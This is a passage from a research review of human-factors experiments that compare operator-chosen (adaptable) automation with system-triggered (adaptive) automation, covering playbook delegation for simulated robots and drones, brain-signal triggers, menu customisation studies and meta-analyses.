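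The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Furukawa built much of the explanation into the model. He assumed that operators take longer to decide when they have more options, and that they have to step in more often with eight robots, for example with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2 when they send a selected group to waypoints. These assumptions make the model produce more work when there are more robots and more options. The model's estimates were also much too low at first for the two interfaces that commanded all the robots at once, and Furukawa improved the fit by changing the assumed probabilities for those interfaces. The simulation shows that the explanation is consistent with the ratings, but testing it would require measuring how long participants spent choosing.

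### When plays are slower than waypoints

In 2006, Peter Squire, Greg Trafton and Raja Parasuraman compared how quickly twelve participants played RoboFlag with five interfaces and with four, six or eight robots. Participants were slower when they could use only the automated behaviours than when they could use only manual control, and having the full choice brought only a marginal gain.

People respond more slowly just after switching from one task to another. Squire and his colleagues found a similar delay when participants switched strategies for controlling their robots. The delay was shorter with the flexible interface than with the one that allowed only fixed automation. One possible reason is that participants with only plays had to find another play that suited the new strategy, while those who also had manual control could redirect a single robot and leave the rest alone.

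A later RoboFlag experiment, also with 12 participants, gave the operator more or fewer robots than the simulated opponent. The researchers again found delays that they attributed to "brittleness", meaning that automated behaviours work well only in the circumstances they were designed for.

These findings can be consistent with the success of plays in the earlier experiments, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a manoeuvre takes 60 seconds by waypoints. A play takes 40 seconds if it fits and 90 if it doesn't, because the operator has to notice the problem and undo the play. An operator who is free to choose uses the play when it fits and waypoints when it doesn't, but needs a few extra seconds to decide.

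| Average time for a manoeuvre | Play fits half the time | Play fits 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | 60 s | 60 s |
| Plays only | 65 s | 50 s |
| Free choice, 8 s to decide | 58 s | 52 s |
| Free choice, 16 s to decide | 66 s | 60 s |

If plays fit only half the time, an operator restricted to plays is slower than one using only waypoints, and a free choice between the two is slightly faster than waypoints alone. If plays fit 80 percent of the time, the operator does best with plays alone, because the option of using waypoints only adds decision time. If deciding takes twice as long, as it might with more robots, the free choice is no better than waypoints alone in either case.

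The calculation assumes that the operator always knows whether a play will fit. An operator who often guesses wrong would gain less from having a choice. So whether plays help depends heavily on how well they suit the test.

### Groups of robots without the Playbook software

A separate group at Brigham Young University studied people managing teams of simulated robots. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) report four experiments with 80 participants in all. They use "playbook" for any style of control in which a person gives high-level commands to groups of robots, so their results bear on the general idea, not on SIFT's product.

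In one experiment, 23 people guided three robots to goals in a maze, and a new goal appeared whenever a robot reached one. Depending on the condition, participants steered the robots directly or pointed to an area and let the robots find the way. The researchers had a model that predicted the team's performance from how quickly a robot does worse when neglected and improves with attention. The model assumed people would deal with the robots in turn.

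In the most complex mazes, participants who had to steer two or three of the robots did better than the model predicted. They had stopped assigning one goal to each robot and instead spread the robots out, as players do in a zone defence, guiding whichever robot was near a new goal and ignoring distant goals. This suggests that people under pressure start to think of the robots as a group even when the interface has no group commands. The explanation came after the results, though, and no comparison group was told to keep taking the robots in turn.

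In another experiment, participants could use one command to move their whole team of robots to a new place in roughly its current formation, but few of them wanted it. Eleven participants used three robots to chase three opponents, and two robots had to be close to an opponent at the same time to tag it. A game of Tetris interrupted the participants at random moments, and they could not see or command the robots until it ended.

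When the robots stopped on arrival, very few participants used the team command, and it did little good during the interruptions. More participants used it in a version where the robots started searching automatically once they arrived and followed any opponent they met. Participants in that version spent more time planning, but the robots stayed in contact with opponents much more during interruptions. This was hybrid automation, since both the operator and the robot could change the robot's behaviour. Goodrich and colleagues drew only general conclusions because there were so few participants and several features changed between versions. Still, the result suggests that the value of a play depends partly on what the vehicles do after it ends, which the RoboFlag studies leave aside.

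How well delegation works may also depend on how far an operator can adjust the details. Thirty participants planned missions in which three robots had to cross dangerous ground and reach three targets, either together or in a set order. With one display, participants could alter a robot's path on a map, and the software changed the other paths to keep the timing right. The other three displays showed no paths. One showed the possible arrival times, another showed the risk to each robot, and the third showed a graph relating the two.

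Participants found working with the map significantly harder and produced plans that exposed the robots to more risk. The map saved time only when the rules closed off parts of the terrain. Goodrich and colleagues concluded that it is sometimes better to let operators adjust qualities of the plan, such as timing and risk, than the behaviour of individual robots.

This finding counts against one of Playbook's claimed advantages, the freedom to go into any level of detail. However, the experiment scored plans only on risks that the software already knew about, so the software could always find a better path than a person. An operator who knows something the software doesn't, such as that a bridge has just collapsed, needs some way to change the route. The finding therefore supports hiding the detail by default, but gives little reason to remove it.

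In one of this group's experiments, sixteen participants solved arithmetic problems while guiding a robot through a maze, either by steering it or by giving it waypoints. When the robot got stuck, participants using waypoints took significantly longer to notice, presumably because they had turned to the arithmetic. The difference disappeared when the interface sounded an alarm and flashed an icon. Delegation is meant to free the operator's attention, so the operator needs a signal when the task goes wrong.

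### Uncrewed aircraft, and plays that do not fit

Three studies moved from robots to uncrewed aircraft. Lisa Fern and Jay Shively (2009) compared levels of automation for one person supervising several aircraft. Studies by Tyler Shaw and colleagues (2010) and Christopher Miller's group (2011) followed. Fern and colleagues at NASA later summarised the three studies as finding that Playbook improved performance on mission tasks and had workload benefits compared with manual control or automation for one aircraft at a time.

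Comparing plays with automation that controls one aircraft at a time is a more demanding test than comparing them with manual control, because the operator has automation in both conditions. The conditions differ in whether one command can coordinate several aircraft. To point cameras from two aircraft at one building, an operator using single-aircraft automation has to give two commands and make sure they agree, while an operator using plays gives one command.

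Shaw and colleagues also asked whether plays make operators worse at handling unexpected events. Participants supervised three simulated aircraft and could delegate at up to three levels of abstraction, and the experimenters varied how often events occurred. Participants then faced an event that the higher-level plays did not suit, so they had to use manual control. They responded fastest when they had the highest-level plays along with the option to revert to manual control, and they also performed best overall in that condition.

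This is encouraging, but the event clearly required manual control, and the participants had practised it recently because they had only just learned the system. An operator who has called plays for a year and seldom flown by hand might react differently.

Miller's group, working for the US Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate, used the term "non-optimal play environments" for situations in which no play exists for what the operator needs or the only available plays fit poorly. The group raised four possible dangers in these situations: complacency, expectation, loss of training and automation bias (a tendency to follow the automation over one's own judgement).

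| Danger | How it might arise with plays | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The operator stops checking a play that usually works | A play that starts well and fails quietly later |
| Expectation | The operator sees what the play usually does, not what it is doing now | A familiar play that behaves differently because of wind or damage |
| Loss of training | The operator has little practice in doing the job by hand | Manual work after a long period of using plays |
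| Automation bias | The operator calls a poor play because it is on the menu | A choice between an available play that fits badly and slower manual work |

The second and third columns of the table are an interpretation, but they show why one unexpected event cannot settle the question. The event in Shaw and colleagues' study comes closest to testing automation bias, because participants had to reject the available plays. It could not test loss of training, which takes longer than a laboratory session to develop. A poorly fitting play is also probably more dangerous than a missing one, because it may look satisfactory until the aircraft arrives at the wrong place.

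### Two operators sharing several aircraft

The NASA study by Fern and colleagues is the most detailed test of plays for uncrewed aircraft, and its results are the least favorable to them. Six pairs of participants shared either three or five simulated drones. One member of each pair watched a building entrance in a town, and the other watched a stretch of suburban road. Both could see all the cameras, but only one person at a time could control a given drone. To borrow a drone, a participant had to request it and wait for the partner's approval.

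Participants had four tasks, in order of priority: attacking high-value targets, tracking military vehicles, marking civilian vehicles as friendly and answering chat messages. A military vehicle became a high-value target when a gun appeared on it. To attack it, the participant had to find the vehicle with a second drone's camera, confirm what it was, get a laser ready, aim it at the vehicle, get a missile ready and fire.

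The study compared three ways of working:

- With manual control, participants set the waypoints and moved each camera themselves.
- With the sensor tools, they could also see where every camera was pointing and would be able to point, keep a constant area in view, and link cameras so that they looked at the same spot.
- With plays, they could order drones to watch a place, survey a road or prepare an attack. The attack play locked the cameras on the target and put the laser and missile on standby, but the participant still had to fire.

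| Average result | Manual | Tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the town | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays had the highest average overall score, as the study's summary reports, but they did not differ significantly from manual control. Only the tools did significantly worse. Participants rated their workload at about the middle of the scale with every method.

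The gap of about 4.6 percentage points probably came mostly from marking civilian vehicles. A correct attack earned 50 points, a tracked military vehicle 20, a marked civilian vehicle 5 and a correct reply 10. In a mission with three high-value targets and seven military vehicles, the maximum score was 500, so plays were ahead by about 23 points. With plays, participants marked 66 percent of the 30 civilian vehicles instead of 58 percent, or about 2.4 more. Each was worth 7 points, because missing one also lost 2 points, so this accounts for about 17 of the 23 points. Slightly more accurate attacks account for most of the rest.

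On this rough reconstruction, plays helped mainly with routine, low-priority work. Fern and colleagues also treat the marking task as secondary, and suggest that plays left participants with more spare capacity. Participants with plays replied to messages more quickly, which supports this explanation. However, they also left more messages unanswered than participants with manual control, which Fern and colleagues see as possible tunnelling, where attention narrows to one part of the job. Each mission had only six messages, and the difference was less than one message.

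Plays and sensor tools both halved attack times in the town. In a crowded street with tall buildings, the slow part of the job was getting a second camera onto the right vehicle, and both methods passed the vehicle's location from one camera to the other. The speed came from sharing the location, which doesn't require plays. Participants scored much lower with the tools than with plays because the tools' connection to each task was less obvious, and new users had to work out when each one would help. Participants still rated tools and plays equally useful, at an average of 6.75 out of 7.

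Increasing the fleet from three drones to five raised the pairs' overall score from 55 to 62 percent of the maximum, a larger gain than plays produced. Workload again did not differ significantly. The improvement was in marking civilians, especially in the town, where accuracy rose from 47 to 60 percent. If plays become more valuable as the fleet grows, they should have helped more with five drones than with three, but the overall scores did not show this. Five drones between two people may be too few for the effect to appear.

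Conditions in this study were nearly ideal for plays, because the mission consisted largely of watching a building, watching a road and attacking targets, and there was one play for each. Fern and colleagues warn that the benefit was directly linked to this match. They argue that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit work that changes often, and that being able to modify plays easily is then critical for operators.

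The statistics also warrant some caution. Twelve people completed 12 missions each, giving 144 results, but partners shared aircraft, so one partner's good mission could make the other's worse. The analysis allowed for differences between individuals but not between pairs, of which there were only six.

### IMPACT and mixed groups of vehicles

In RoboFlag and the NASA study, operators chose from a handful of plays, most of them simple. The Air Force Research Laboratory's IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) has a larger repertoire. The operator supervises uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats (collectively "UxVs"), typically to defend a military base. They can call a play by clicking an icon or speaking, then add conditions, such as which vehicle to use or whether speed matters more than fuel. As with Playbook, software fills in whatever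 the operator leaves open. A separate display lists the plays in progress.

In 2017 the laboratory reported a first evaluation of the whole station. Participants handled a simulated base-defence mission with IMPACT and with a simpler baseline station, and the results favoured IMPACT. This comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from plays, because IMPACT also adds software that recommends vehicles, a route planner and new displays. Good recommendations might help a supervisor as much as being able to give orders quickly through plays.

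Army researchers used a related simulation to study how operators decide whether to accept a recommended plan. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado, Jessie Chen and colleagues, 30 participants commanded a mix of vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended two plans for each mission. The agent's first choice was not always the better plan. Some displays showed only the basic plan, others added the agent's reasoning, and the most detailed also showed the projected outcomes and their uncertainty.

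Participants made better use of the recommendations when the display explained more, and they took no longer and reported no higher workload. The result is useful for Playbook-like systems, but every participant used the same kind of delegation, so the experiment tests how to present a plan, not whether operators should delegate by plays.

More recently, *Evaluation of Playbook Delegation Approach in Human-Autonomy Teaming for Single Pilot Operations* (Tokadli, Dorneich and Matessa, 2021) applied playbook delegation to aircraft that one pilot would fly with automation as a partner. The pilot is inside the aircraft and cannot treat it as one of several. A Radboud University thesis, *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams*, places playbook delegation between task-based delegation, in which the person assigns individual tasks, and goal-based delegation, in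 which the person states only the result. Comparing all three is more informative than comparing plays with waypoints, because plays could do worse than either extreme. Stating a goal takes less effort than calling a play, and assigning tasks gives more control.

### What the comparisons can support

Perceptronics Solutions (2007) wrote that little empirical research existed on people supervising uncrewed vehicles, particularly with support from automation. More studies have appeared since then, but many share the same limits.

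Most of these experiments had few participants, which makes small differences hard to detect. The 12 participants in the NASA study were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown aircraft or served in the military. They may have been unusually good at steering cameras by hand, which would make plays look less useful than they would be for other people. They had about 90 minutes of briefing and practice before they learned the first of the three control methods. Short training could favour plays, because a novice can use a button marked "Surveillance" at once, or put them at a disadvantage, because participants have little time to learn when a play tends to fail.

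The comparisons also mix two reasons why an operator with plays may do better than one with waypoints: a play is a more powerful command, and the operator chose when to use it. Only the second reason supports adaptable automation. The RoboFlag experiments separate the two better than most, because they include people who had plays but no choice. Their results favour choice with four robots and show no benefit from it with eight.

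None of the uncrewed-aircraft studies by Fern and Shively, Shaw's group or NASA compared plays with automation that changed its level according to the operator's workload or performance. The robots in the Brigham Young chase changed their own behaviour in response to opponents or obstacles, regardless of whether the operator was overloaded. A computer that called the same plays at well-chosen moments might do as well as the operator, or better when the operator is busiest.

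Miller, of SIFT, is an author of the 2005 RoboFlag paper, the study by Shaw and colleagues, and the 2011 work on unsuitable plays. The NASA study has three authors who had published with him before. The Brigham Young experiments are the most independent of these studies. They and the NASA study are less favorable to plays than the RoboFlag work. Few people used the group command in the Brigham Young experiments, and the overall score in the NASA study was no better than with manual control. This difference could reflect the developer's influence on the other studies, but it could equally reflect different tasks, and the RoboFlag researchers did report that the benefit disappeared with eight robots.

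## Experiments that compare the two directly, and reviews that pool them

Most experiments on plays or on adaptive automation did not compare the two designs. The few that tested both on similar tasks used different triggers and different ways for operators to choose the level of autonomy, which probably explains some of the disagreement between their results.

### A brain signal against a button

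*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments with 40 students each. The students did several tasks at once, modelled on a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched four gauges that a computer normally corrected. The computer missed 10 percent of faults for half the students and 35 percent for the rest, and a student had ten seconds to notice a missed fault and press a key.

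At the end of each 15-minute run, the screen went blank and the students had to recall the readings on five smaller displays, such as oil pressure and heading. Their score was the measure of situation awareness.

Only the joystick task switched between manual and automatic. In the first experiment, the switching for half the students depended on the engagement index, the ratio of brain-wave strengths that the NASA researchers had used. Each of the other students received the same sequence of switches as a partner in that group. This is the yoked control that the Air Force researchers recommended for performance triggers.

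Bailey and colleagues expected the brain-triggered group to do better, but it did not differ significantly from its yoked group on any of the three tasks or on workload. The only sign of a benefit was in situation awareness, among students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. Those who had someone else's sequence of switches recalled the displays poorly, while those who had their own recalled them about as well as everyone else. This analysis compared groups of about nine people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

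It is also hard to reconcile with an experiment by Sebok and colleagues (2003), which O'Hara and Higgins describe in their review for the US nuclear regulator. Students did a tracking task with help that came on when their brain signals indicated rising workload. They tracked better and reported less workload than students who received help on a yoked schedule or at random. The evidence that timing help by brain signals works better than using a yoked schedule is therefore mixed.

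In Bailey's second experiment, students could press the space bar to automate the tracking task for ten seconds, the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment. The task then returned to manual. Yoked partners again received automation for the same periods, but could not trigger it themselves.

| Average result | Brain signal | Yoked to brain signal | Button | Yoked to button |
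|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Error in managing fuel | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Missed faults that the student caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Displays recalled correctly | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |

Students with the button managed the fuel significantly worse than their yoked partners and rated their workload 13 points higher. Both groups had the same amount of automation at the same times, so the difference probably came from having to watch for the right moment and act on it. This is some of the cleanest evidence that choosing when to use automation adds to workload.

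When Bailey and colleagues compared the brain-signal group with the button group, the only significant difference was in workload, at 58.6 against 73.5. Most of that gap comes from the button group, which scored 13 points above its own yoked group. The brain-signal group scored about 5 points below its own, which was not a significant difference. The two groups also came from separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned to one version or the other, and only the brain-signal group wore electrodes.

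Students who pressed the button more often tracked worse and reported more workload. Pressing the button may have distracted them, or students who were tracking badly may have asked for help more often. The analysis treated three runs by each of 18 students as 54 independent observations, which makes the evidence for the relationship look stronger than it is.

The button was a weak form of adaptable automation because the operator had to keep pressing it to get brief relief. Suppose, with invented figures, that deciding to press it and pressing it took two seconds of attention and gave ten seconds of relief. The effort would use up a fifth of the relief. If an instruction took 20 seconds and handed over ten minutes of work, the effort would use up only a thirtieth. Bailey's result is therefore strong evidence against help that the operator must keep renewing, but much weaker evidence against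 a play.

### Process control, drones and submarines

In 2012 Jürgen Sauer, Chung-Shan Kao and David Wastell published a comparison that used a simulation of a highly automated industrial process. They assigned each of 36 people to one of three versions. In one, the operator chose the level of automation; in another, it changed after certain events; and in the third, it changed when the operator's performance did. Participants trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in quiet and partly in loud noise meant to cause stress.

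No version was clearly better for performance, but people who chose the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups, which conflicts with Bailey's result.

Sauer, Nickel and Wastell followed this up in 2013 with an experiment that compared adaptable automation with three fixed levels. Adaptable automation was better than a low or medium fixed level for workload, effort and diagnosing faults. This is evidence that letting operators choose the level can be better than fixing it, but the experiment did not compare operator control with system control. Reviewers have described the findings differently. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) cites the article for the claim that overall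 performance is higher when the system controls the changes, while workload is lower, and awareness and trust higher, when the operator does. The claim about system control probably comes from the article's discussion of earlier research.

In a 2012 experiment by Kidwell and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, one person supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles. The level of automation for analysing images either followed the participant's scores on four types of task, or the participant changed it at will. When participants controlled the level, their workload was higher, as in Bailey's experiment, but they also detected changes better and were more confident in their decisions.

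Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft (2017) studied people who tracked vessels around a simulated submarine. The automation gathered and analysed information but left the decisions to the operator. Across three experiments, they tested automation that was always on, automation that participants turned on and off, and automation that turned on and off with the task load, and compared each with no automation.

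Leaving the automation on improved performance and reduced workload. Letting participants turn it on and off improved both moderately, and switching it according to task load improved neither. All three versions reduced situation awareness and worsened performance on an unautomated task that used the same information. None made participants significantly worse when they had to return to manual work.

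Park, Endsley and Padir (2018) found the opposite with one operator directing several agents. Saghafian and colleagues report that performance was significantly better and workload lower with adaptive than with adaptable automation.

| Study | Task, and trigger for the adaptive version | Performance | Workload | Awareness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Flight-like tasks; brain signal | No significant difference | Higher with adaptable | No significant difference |
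| Sauer and colleagues (2012) | Process control in quiet and noise; events, or the operator's performance | No clear difference | Highest with the performance trigger | More confidence with adaptable |
| Kidwell and colleagues | Several vehicles; the operator's performance | Adaptable better at detecting changes | Higher with adaptable | More confidence with adaptable |
| Chen and colleagues | Submarine tracking; task load | Adaptable better than no automation, adaptive not | Adaptable lower than no automation, adaptive not | Both worse than no automation |
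| Park and colleagues | One operator directing several agents | Adaptive better | Lower with adaptive | – |

Counting the studies that favor adaptive or adaptable automation would be a poor way to decide which is better, because Bailey's comparison is across two experiments, Chen's relies on a shared baseline, and the studies used different measures.

### Why the results disagree

The type of trigger is one likely reason. In Sauer's 2012 experiment, automation triggered by events was no more burdensome than automation the operator controlled, so the extra workload, fatigue and anxiety seem to come from the performance trigger, not from adaptive automation in general. Johnson suggests that operators with such a trigger may worry about losing control when they perform poorly. Kidwell's adaptive version was also triggered by performance, yet participants found it less work than choosing the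 level themselves. Its software combined scores from four types of task, so a single mistake may not have triggered an obvious intervention.

Some triggers may also have changed the automation at poor moments. Bailey's brain signal did no better than a borrowed schedule. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) reported in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* that the Air Force's performance trigger did not do significantly better than a timer. If a trigger carries little information, a comparison of adaptable and adaptive automation is really a comparison of changes the operator chooses with changes that come at more or less arbitrary times. The operator then has a good chance of timing the changes better, and adaptable automation can do worse only because choosing takes effort.

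Task load should matter as well, because adaptive automation is meant for work whose demands rise and fall. Bailey and colleagues varied the reliability of the gauge automation but did not build busy and quiet periods into the runs, so their adaptive system had few peaks in load to respond to. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen's team varied the load, tied the automation to it, and still found no gain.

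Operators who control the automation can also use more of it. In Chen's experiments, automation that was always on helped performance the most, so participants who switched it on early and left it on would have done better than a system that reserved it for the peaks. That result would mainly be evidence about how much help people had, not about who should decide. Bailey's yoked groups rule out this explanation within each experiment, so their results are easier to interpret than the small size of the groups might suggest.

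The effort of choosing differed too. Bailey's students had to ask again every ten seconds, whereas participants in the Air Force simulation set a level that could stay in force while they did something else. Kidwell still found that choosing added workload, so a longer-lasting choice reduces that workload but doesn't remove it. Bailey's students had 20 minutes of practice. Sauer's participants had three hours of training and four hours of testing, long enough for choosing a level to become routine.

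Finally, the answer depends on what the experimenter measures. Saghafian and colleagues point out that workload appeared lower under the operator's control when researchers relied on ratings, but lower under the system's control when Park's team combined ratings with objective measures. People may rate work they control as lighter than it is, or the objective measures may miss something people notice, such as the strain of not knowing what the system will do next. The two kinds of measure can also respond to different parts of the job. Kidwell's participants did better at detecting changes, while the automation was helping with image analysis.

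### Which results bear out the trade-off

Funk and Miller's trade-off predicts that operators will have more workload when they make the decisions and face more surprises when the system does. Bailey's second experiment and Kidwell's support the first prediction. The results for Sauer's performance trigger and Chen's load trigger go against it, since neither trigger made the work easier than letting people choose.

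These contrary results are consistent with the trade-off, because Miller and his co-workers state it for a system of a given competence. An adaptive system that changes level at the wrong moments has low competence, so it can be both tiring and surprising without contradicting them. But this makes the claim hard to test, because anyone can call an adaptive system incompetent when it fails to reduce workload. To prevent this, researchers would need to measure competence separately, for example by checking how often the system's changes match those an expert observer would make.

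The second prediction has hardly been tested. The table above includes no counts of mode errors and no measures of whether operators could foresee the next change. Bailey's awareness test asked about readings that followed a fixed script regardless of who was steering, so a student could have been wrong about the tracking task's mode several times in a run and still scored full marks. Sauer's and Kidwell's participants felt more confident with adaptable automation, which fits the idea that it surprised them less, but people may also feel confident simply because they are in charge.

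The experiments therefore give reasonable evidence of the drawbacks of adaptable automation but very little evidence of the drawbacks of adaptive automation. An experiment that measures workload but not surprise will tend to find only the drawbacks of adaptable automation.

### A parallel from software menus

Researchers on office software have come closer to measuring surprise, because a menu is easy to change. In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Findlater and McGrenere claimed to be the first to compare how efficiently people work with interfaces that adapt themselves and interfaces that people adapt. They used split menus, which put four items in a section at the top for quick access.

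In the static version, the top section held the four items that would come up most often in the test, an ideal choice that a designer could make only by knowing the test in advance. In the adaptive version, software filled two places with frequently used items and two with recently used ones. In the adaptable version, the top section began empty, and people moved items into it by clicking arrows beside them.

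The 27 participants each completed two blocks of the same 200 selections with every version. The selections came from a log of an administrative assistant's work in Microsoft Word and were relabelled to hide their origin, so "File, New" might become "Cities, Paris". Participants could customise the adaptable menus only in the break between the two blocks, and the results come from the second block.

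| Average time for 200 selections | Static | Adaptable | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 participants | 306.5 s | 318.8 s | 331.6 s |
| The 22 who customised properly | 301.8 s | 300.7 s | 326.9 s |

The static menu was significantly faster than the adaptive one, regardless of the order in which people used them. The adaptable menu was also faster than the adaptive one, and about as fast as the ideal static one, except among people who used it first. They were significantly slower with it than with the static menu, and their group included four of the five participants who failed to customise properly. People who had already used a menu with a helpful top section apparently understood why one was worth making. The failures were not due to difficulty, since moving an item took a single click.

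Fifteen participants liked the adaptable menu best, eight the adaptive one and four the static one. Sixteen thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menu, although it was not significantly faster than the static one in any order. People may therefore overestimate how well they work with a system they control, which is a reason for caution about the ratings in the cockpit and drone studies.

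Customising took participants 142 seconds on average, and those who did it properly then saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu. At that rate, they would recover the time spent customising after roughly 1,100 selections, or about five months at the assistant's rate of use. A person who will use the same menus for years should customise them, while a temporary worker might reasonably not bother. Much the same holds for an operator deciding whether to set up plays for a job that may soon change.

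The experiment by Gajos and colleagues isolates unpredictability, which Findlater and McGrenere's does not. The 23 participants had to find buttons in pop-up menus, and a separate toolbar showed copies of eight buttons they might need. In half the conditions, the toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most participants worked out. In the other half, its contents changed at random, although participants often assumed that the software was trying to predict what they wanted. The experimenters also set the toolbar to contain the right button either 50 or 70 percent of the time.

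| Toolbar | Time to finish | Used when it held the right button | "In control", out of 7 | "Frustrating", out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, right 50% of the time | 196 s | 69% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Predictable, right 50% of the time | 199 s | 73% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Random, right 70% of the time | 176 s | 89% | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Predictable, right 70% of the time | 177 s | 84% | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Gajos and colleagues found that predictability made people feel more in control but did not make them faster, while greater accuracy did both. People were quicker and less frustrated with the random toolbar that was right 70 percent of the time than with the predictable one that was right half the time. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use, but concluded that a large gain in accuracy can outweigh a loss of predictability.

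That conclusion favours adaptive systems, but the design made their mistakes easy to recover from. A wrong guess required only a glance at the toolbar, and the button the participant wanted was still in its usual place. In Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menu, items moved between the two sections, and six participants complained that this inconsistency was frustrating. Mistakes are less harmful when an adaptive system adds an option than when it rearranges the work, as automation does when it takes over a flight task or hands it back.

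### What the reviews pool

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, usually because small experiments disagree. Johnson's meta-analysis covers the years 2000 to 2025 and narrowed 280 database records to about 50 full articles, of which it kept 35 studies. The averages are in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' means divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. The last column of the table converts each figure, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

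| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average person with variable automation would outdo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload (positive means less) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |
| Trust | 0.40 | wider | 66% |

These figures don't show whether adaptive or adaptable automation is better. Johnson included studies that compared automation whose level changed, whether the system or the user started the change, with fixed automation or manual control. The comparisons therefore don't set the two designs against each other. Johnson recorded who had the authority in each study but gives no separate effect for each kind. In the discussion, Johnson favours systems that adapt on their own and let the user override them quickly, but bases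 this preference on individual studies and argument.

Mixing fixed automation and manual control in the comparison group is a further problem, because an advantage over manual control may have nothing to do with the timing of the help. The average effect against fixed automation alone might be smaller, and it is the one that matters to a designer deciding whether to make the automation variable.

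Johnson also reports that triggers based on the operator's state had the strongest effects, followed by those based on events, and that those based on performance had the smallest and least consistent effects. This agrees with Sauer's 2012 results, but Johnson gives no figures for the ranking and says the field needs open data before anyone can analyse such differences properly.

There are other reasons to treat the averages as rough. The paper describes standard tests of how much the studies differed but reports no values for them. The intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which would be a coincidence if different numbers of studies measured each outcome. The reference list names only about a dozen experiments, so a reader cannot check which 35 were included. Johnson also cites Sauer's 2012 experiment as a case where adaptive and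 non-adaptive automation performed alike, although the level of automation varied in all three of its groups.

Saghafian and colleagues searched five databases in November 2022 and found 14,001 records from 2013 onwards, including 6,410 duplicates. They kept the 44 that used the term "adaptive automation", and then the 14 of those that reported empirical findings. Six of the 14 concerned cars, five aerospace and one ships, and two had no particular sector. They sorted the findings into themes without averaging them, and drew a diagram of the general tendencies, which they say does not represent statistical correlations.

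They concluded that adaptive automation tends to give better overall performance, that adaptable automation tends to give better awareness and more trust, and that neither reliably controls workload. They also wrote that more research is needed to show whether adaptive automation is superior. Their search biases the evidence, because its start date excludes the experiments by Bailey, Kidwell and Sauer's 2012 team, and its search term would miss a study that spoke only of "adaptable" automation or of delegation. They acknowledge that they may have left out relevant articles.

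Two American government reviews are similarly biased towards adaptive automation. For *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) searched for "adaptive automation" and related terms but not for "adaptable". They found 2,555 articles, of which 133 remained after they removed duplicates and checked titles and abstracts. Most of those were reviews or design papers that mentioned adaptive automation as a possibility. Only 13 had applied it in aviation, although Vogl and colleagues call the subject increasingly essential.

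Vogl and colleagues drew 40 recommendations from the 13 articles and condensed them, by their own judgement, into ten. The first is to adjust the division of tasks by monitoring the pilot's mental state in real time. The third is to keep manual intervention available, and the fourth is to let pilots tailor the automation to their preferences. Together, these three describe a hybrid of adaptive and adaptable automation. The laboratory plans to use the list as guidelines for its own systems. The recommendations summarise what researchers advise, and the 13 applications were too different for Vogl and colleagues to compare how well they worked.

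O'Hara and Higgins (2020), writing for the nuclear regulator, used "adaptive automation" to cover adaptable automation too, counting the operator's command as a trigger alongside events, performance and the operator's state. They concluded that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation, but noted limited evidence that it helped people recognise failures and recover from them.

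Their review is more careful than most about what individual experiments show. They point out that Shaw and colleagues' 2010 experiment compared two delegation conditions with manual control, so it cannot separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of having automation. In a driving study by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, the adaptive system sounded alerts while the fixed one only displayed information, so the alerts may explain the difference in results. They make similar objections to two more studies that had no fixed automation for comparison.

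The broad definition leaves a gap between the systems tested and those in use. O'Hara and Higgins report that all the adaptive systems they describe in the nuclear industry change level when the operator commands it, and they did not expect other triggers in the near term. Yet most of the experiments in their account of normal operations used performance or the operator's state as the trigger. Good results from a system that monitors the operator's brain activity or performance do not show that a control-room crew will pick the right level at the right moment.

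Gloria Calhoun of the Air Force Research Laboratory makes the strongest case for adaptable automation in her 2022 article *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. According to Saghafian and colleagues, she argues that direct comparisons favour it for both task performance and perceived workload. Calhoun co-wrote two such comparisons, the one with Kidwell and a 2018 experiment with Heath Ruff that added a hybrid condition to a surveillance task, so she was partly assessing her own group's work.

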